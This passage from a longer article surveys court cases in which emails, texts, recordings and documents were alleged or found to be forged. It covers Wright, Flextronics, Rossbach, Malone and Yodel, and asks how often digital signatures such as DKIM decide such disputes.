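The second allegation concerned a digital signature. In May 2016 Wright published what appeared to be a text about Jean-Paul Sartre, newly signed with one of Satoshi's private keys. People in the Bitcoin community soon traced the signature to a public Bitcoin transaction from 2009. It didn't match the Sartre text. Wright said he had never meant the text as proof, but the judge found that he had invented this excuse afterwards.

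The signature disproved Wright's claim because the claim depended on his producing one. Someone like Trivedi can rarely prove forgery this way, since a forger can usually leave an email unsigned and still expect people to believe it.

### The email that nobody could find

In the dispute between Flextronics and the drinks company, Schwab's email should have reached at least eight devices if it had been real, but nobody found it on any of them. That absence decided the case, and Feinerman called the expert's forensic findings about Outlook and fonts "unnecessary icing on the cake".

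The companies' later correspondence also made no sense if Schwab had returned the contract in November 2014. Flextronics was still asking for a signed copy in December, and one of Schwab's colleagues replied, "I will get it signed". Schwab had a strong motive too, because the contract limited Flextronics' liability to $2 million and the drinks company wanted $280 million.

Schwab's explanations also changed. The company first said the original email had disappeared when his laptop crashed, but he later swore he had deleted it to keep his folders tidy. When the judge ordered him to say whether he had sent it, he resigned and invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

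The drinks company's own expert had found more evidence against the company. He searched two of Schwab's hard drives and found no trace of the email. He did find the amended contracts, which were supposedly signed on November 23, 2014, but the files were created on March 17 and 19, 2015, the days Schwab sent them to Flextronics. The company did not reveal these searches until both sides had finished their written arguments.

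### Text messages that the phone could not have shown

Andrea Rossbach, a nurse, sued the New York hospital that had fired her, alleging that her supervisor, Norman Morales, had sexually harassed her. Her main documentary evidence was an image of suggestive text messages under his name. She testified that she had received the messages on an iPhone 5 in 2017 and had photographed its damaged screen with a newer iPhone.

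In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, Cote (2021) found that the image showed no damage to the screen. It also included a heart-eyes emoji in a design that Apple introduced with version 13 of its phone software, but an iPhone 5 can't run versions later than 10. Other details didn't match any version. For example, an empty message box on an iPhone contains the words "iMessage" or "Text Message", but the one in the image was blank.

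The file also lacked the metadata of an iPhone photograph, although Rossbach had supplied it as the original.

Rossbach's expert pointed out that people can change how their phones look, but he had not examined her iPhone 5 or shown that any setting would produce these features. The hospital's examiners couldn't search the phone because the passcode she gave them did not work. She had also disposed of the newer phone during the lawsuit.

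Judge Cote found that the messages were fabricated but did not decide whether Morales had harassed Rossbach in some other way. Cote thought a trial would be pointless because no reasonable juror would believe Rossbach's testimony after learning about the fabrication.

### Two copies of the same email

In *Malone v. Weiss* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, each side accused the other of altering an email. John Malone's company had bought Howard and Wendy Weiss's business, which found medical experts for injury lawyers. Malone then sued the Weisses for withholding the business's files, supposedly because he had to finish his training first.

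In Malone's copy of an email dated February 8, 2016, he told the Weisses, "We are interested in cutting off training." In their copy, sent at exactly the same time, he said he was not interested in doing so. When he saw their version at his deposition, he said they had "obviously modified" his email.

Brian Halpin, a forensic examiner, searched both sides' computers. He found the Weisses' version of the email on their computers and in three places on Malone's, including a backup file and a deleted PDF, but he did not find Malone's version on any of the computers. If the Weisses had altered the email after receiving it, it is hard to see how their version would have got into a backup on Malone's computer.

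Malone's other documents had problems too. He had dated one email Friday, December 19, 2015, but that day was a Saturday. Metadata showed that somebody had changed Wendy Weiss's pay in a contract from $100 to $75 an hour, 41 days after Malone sent her the original. Malone said he had pasted emails into Word to preserve them, but Halpin found no such Word files.

Malone's lawyer argued that the changes were unimportant because much of what the forgeries said was true. One invented email said that Wendy Weiss was working on more than 150 cases, and she agreed that this was about right. The judge replied that the forgeries were central to the case because they made it look as if the Weisses had refused to hand over the files.

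The opinion does not mention a DKIM signature on the Weisses' copy, but a valid one might have settled which version was real without a search of anyone's computer.

### Standards of proof and sanctions

The three American judges used different standards of proof, but each ended the forger's claims:

| Case | Standard of proof | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Flextronics | More likely than not | Counterclaim dismissed, and legal fees for exposing the forgery |
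| Rossbach | Clear and convincing evidence | Remaining claims dismissed, and $157,026 in fees and costs |
| Malone | None named | All claims dismissed, but no fees |

Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard than the usual civil one but lower than the criminal one. The choice of standard did not affect these results. Feinerman thought the evidence against Schwab met even the criminal standard, Cote called the evidence against Rossbach "overwhelming", and the Pennsylvania judge used similar language about Malone.

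The courts limited the penalties. Feinerman refused to let Flextronics also win its own claims automatically, and the Pennsylvania judge thought dismissal was punishment enough. In *Rossbach et al. v. Montefiore Medical Center et al* (2023), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the sanctions against Rossbach but overturned the one against her lawyers, because Cote had not expressly found that they acted in bad faith. The appeals court sent that question back to Cote.

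According to a summary of Mills, Munshani also had to pay the neutral expert's fees and the defendants' legal costs of uncovering his forgery.

### Recent cases

Courts decided two recent forgery disputes more on witnesses and comparisons than on metadata. In December 2025 the High Court in London rejected a claim to more than 54% of the shares in Yodel, a British delivery company. The claim relied on a document supposedly signed in June 2024 by Jacob Corlett, then Yodel's only director. Erskine Chambers' *Yodel Delivery Network Limited v Corlett* reports that the court found Corlett had backdated the document and forged his mother's signature as a witness. The court based this mainly on the cross-examination of Corlett and his mother and on handwriting evidence.

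EDRM, an organisation for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, describes a 2025 California case in which the plaintiffs submitted recorded testimony that appeared to be AI-generated. The judge compared a recording of one witness with other exhibits that supposedly showed the same person. One plaintiff then said that some witnesses were dead or that she could not contact them, which made the judge more suspicious. The court ordered the plaintiffs to explain why it should not end their case.

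Lawyers can sometimes catch a false email before a judge has to consider it. After claimants used AI to compile emails, the law firm Ashurst compared them with its client's records and found wrong dates and added wording.

### When a claim of forgery fails

People who call a record fake tend to lose when they have little more than suspicion. *Evidence Sufficient to Demonstrate that Audio Recording Was Not a Deepfake* (Berman, 2026) describes a Virginia case in which Burnley had settled a dispute with his neighbour, Walburn, under an agreement that barred him from contacting Walburn's employer. In June 2024, a caller who gave the name Tyrone Jackson rang the employer and made accusations about Walburn. Burnley said the voice in the recording of the call was somebody else's or an AI clone of his own.

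Walburn's supervisor explained in a sworn statement how the company had recorded the call and passed it on. Walburn swore that he recognised the voice. That was weak evidence that the voice was not a good clone, and Walburn had spoken to Burnley only two or three times, four or five years earlier.

The rest of the evidence was stronger. Burnley had previously sworn that he contacted Walburn's former employer with nearly identical accusations. The judge also gave him a chance to deny under oath that the voice was his, and he declined. Berman mentions no technical test of the recording, and the court did not need one to reject an unsupported claim.

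The claimant in the English case *Ndungu v SPG* failed for similar reasons after alleging that the defendant had forged the minutes of three meetings and an internal email. According to Norfolk Chamber's *Keeping it AI-uthentic in court*, the claimant offered too little evidence and had neither served the required notice nor set out the forgery claim properly. Deka Chambers' *The Dekagram* (2025) says the judge distinguished challenging a document's authenticity from positively alleging forgery. Someone in Trivedi's position could therefore make the other side prove that an email was authentic without having to prove who forged it.

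Unusual features may also have innocent explanations. In March 2026 another English judge found a disputed settlement agreement genuine, although a document expert had identified several anomalies. Solicitors Journal's *UAB Business Enterprise v Oneta Limited* explains that the print was close to the edge of the page because somebody had shortened the text to fit cut paper. The third page looked different because it was a reprint that added a missing signature block.

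The agreement also contained valid login codes for the company's entry in the official register. The judge saw no plausible way for the codes to be there unless Laimonas Jakstys, one of the claimants who disputed the agreement, had provided them. The codes worked rather like a private key, because they linked the document to somebody who knew a secret that an outsider could not simply have guessed.

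### What an author's name in a file proves

A Malaysian appeal from February 2026 concerned a much weaker link between a document and its supposed source. Somebody sent Malaysia's anti-corruption commission an anonymous letter about Sundra Rajoo, and the letter circulated widely by email and WhatsApp. The file's metadata listed "Leaderonomics" as its author, so he sued the company of that name for defamation.

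The Court of Appeal dismissed Sundra Rajoo's case, according to my-caselaw's unofficial summary of *Sundra Rajoo a/l Nadarajah v Leaderonomics Sdn Bhd* (2026). The metadata showed only that somebody had created the document on a device with a particular username, not that the letter had been sent from one of the company's devices.

Neither a key nor a username proves who used it, but a username is weaker evidence because anyone can choose one. The name "cwright" was stronger evidence in the Bitcoin case because it appeared with an internet address and a mailbox that other evidence connected to Wright.

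### How often signatures decided the matter

Including the *Loh* divorce, there are six cases here in which a court found fabrication and the main evidence is clear:

| Case | Other people's copies or records | A detail impossible at the stated date | Search of a device | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's 2019 email | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flextronics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
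| Malone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rossbach | No | Yes | No | No |
| *Loh* | No | No | No | No |
| Yodel | No | No | No | No |

The only exceptions are other documents in Wright's case, where a reused signature exposed one false claim and a failed authentication check helped expose another. No widely reported judgment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on a DKIM check, and none of the recent decisions described here seems to have depended on a content credential or a trusted timestamp.

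A DKIM signature could not have helped much in some of the six cases. Schwab and Wright could both have sent validly signed emails with false dates, Rossbach's evidence was an image, and Corlett's was a signed share document. DKIM would have been most useful in *Malone*, where somebody had altered the text of a real email.

Signatures could still save people a lot of money in suitable cases. Rossbach's fabrication cost the hospital more than $157,000, and Flextronics needed an expert and a three-day hearing. In both cases, a court could also order the other side to answer questions and produce evidence. Outside a lawsuit, someone who disowns an email usually can't compel the other side to do either, so a signed original in a third party's mailbox may be the only strong evidence available.

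### Forgeries that never reach a judgment

These cases are a poor guide to forgery in general, because no judgment describes a forgery that nobody detected. Suppose people submit 100 forged emails to courts, 60 careless and 40 careful. If examiners expose half of the careless forgeries but only one in 20 of the careful ones, the judgments will cover 30 careless forgeries and two careful ones. Someone who read them all would think 94% of forgers are careless, when the true figure is 60%.

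This probably makes looking for anachronisms like Rossbach's emoji and Wright's header seem more useful than it is. It may also make such findings seem more certain than they usually are, since American judges generally dismiss cases only for the clearest and most serious misconduct.

Court decisions may also leave out disputes that a signature check resolved. If an accuser's email contradicts a validly signed original, the accuser has good reason to settle or drop the claim, and then no judge writes about the signature. Even if the six cases were a random sample, finding no signature among them would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with signatures deciding up to about 39% of such cases.

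Courts also sometimes wrongly find that a record was forged, or rely on flawed reasoning to do so. Solicitors Journal's *Peters v Joseph* describes a dispute over a London house in which a county court had found that a declaration of trust was forged. In 2026 the High Court admitted new documents, identified two serious flaws in the first judge's reasoning, and sent the case back for a new trial.
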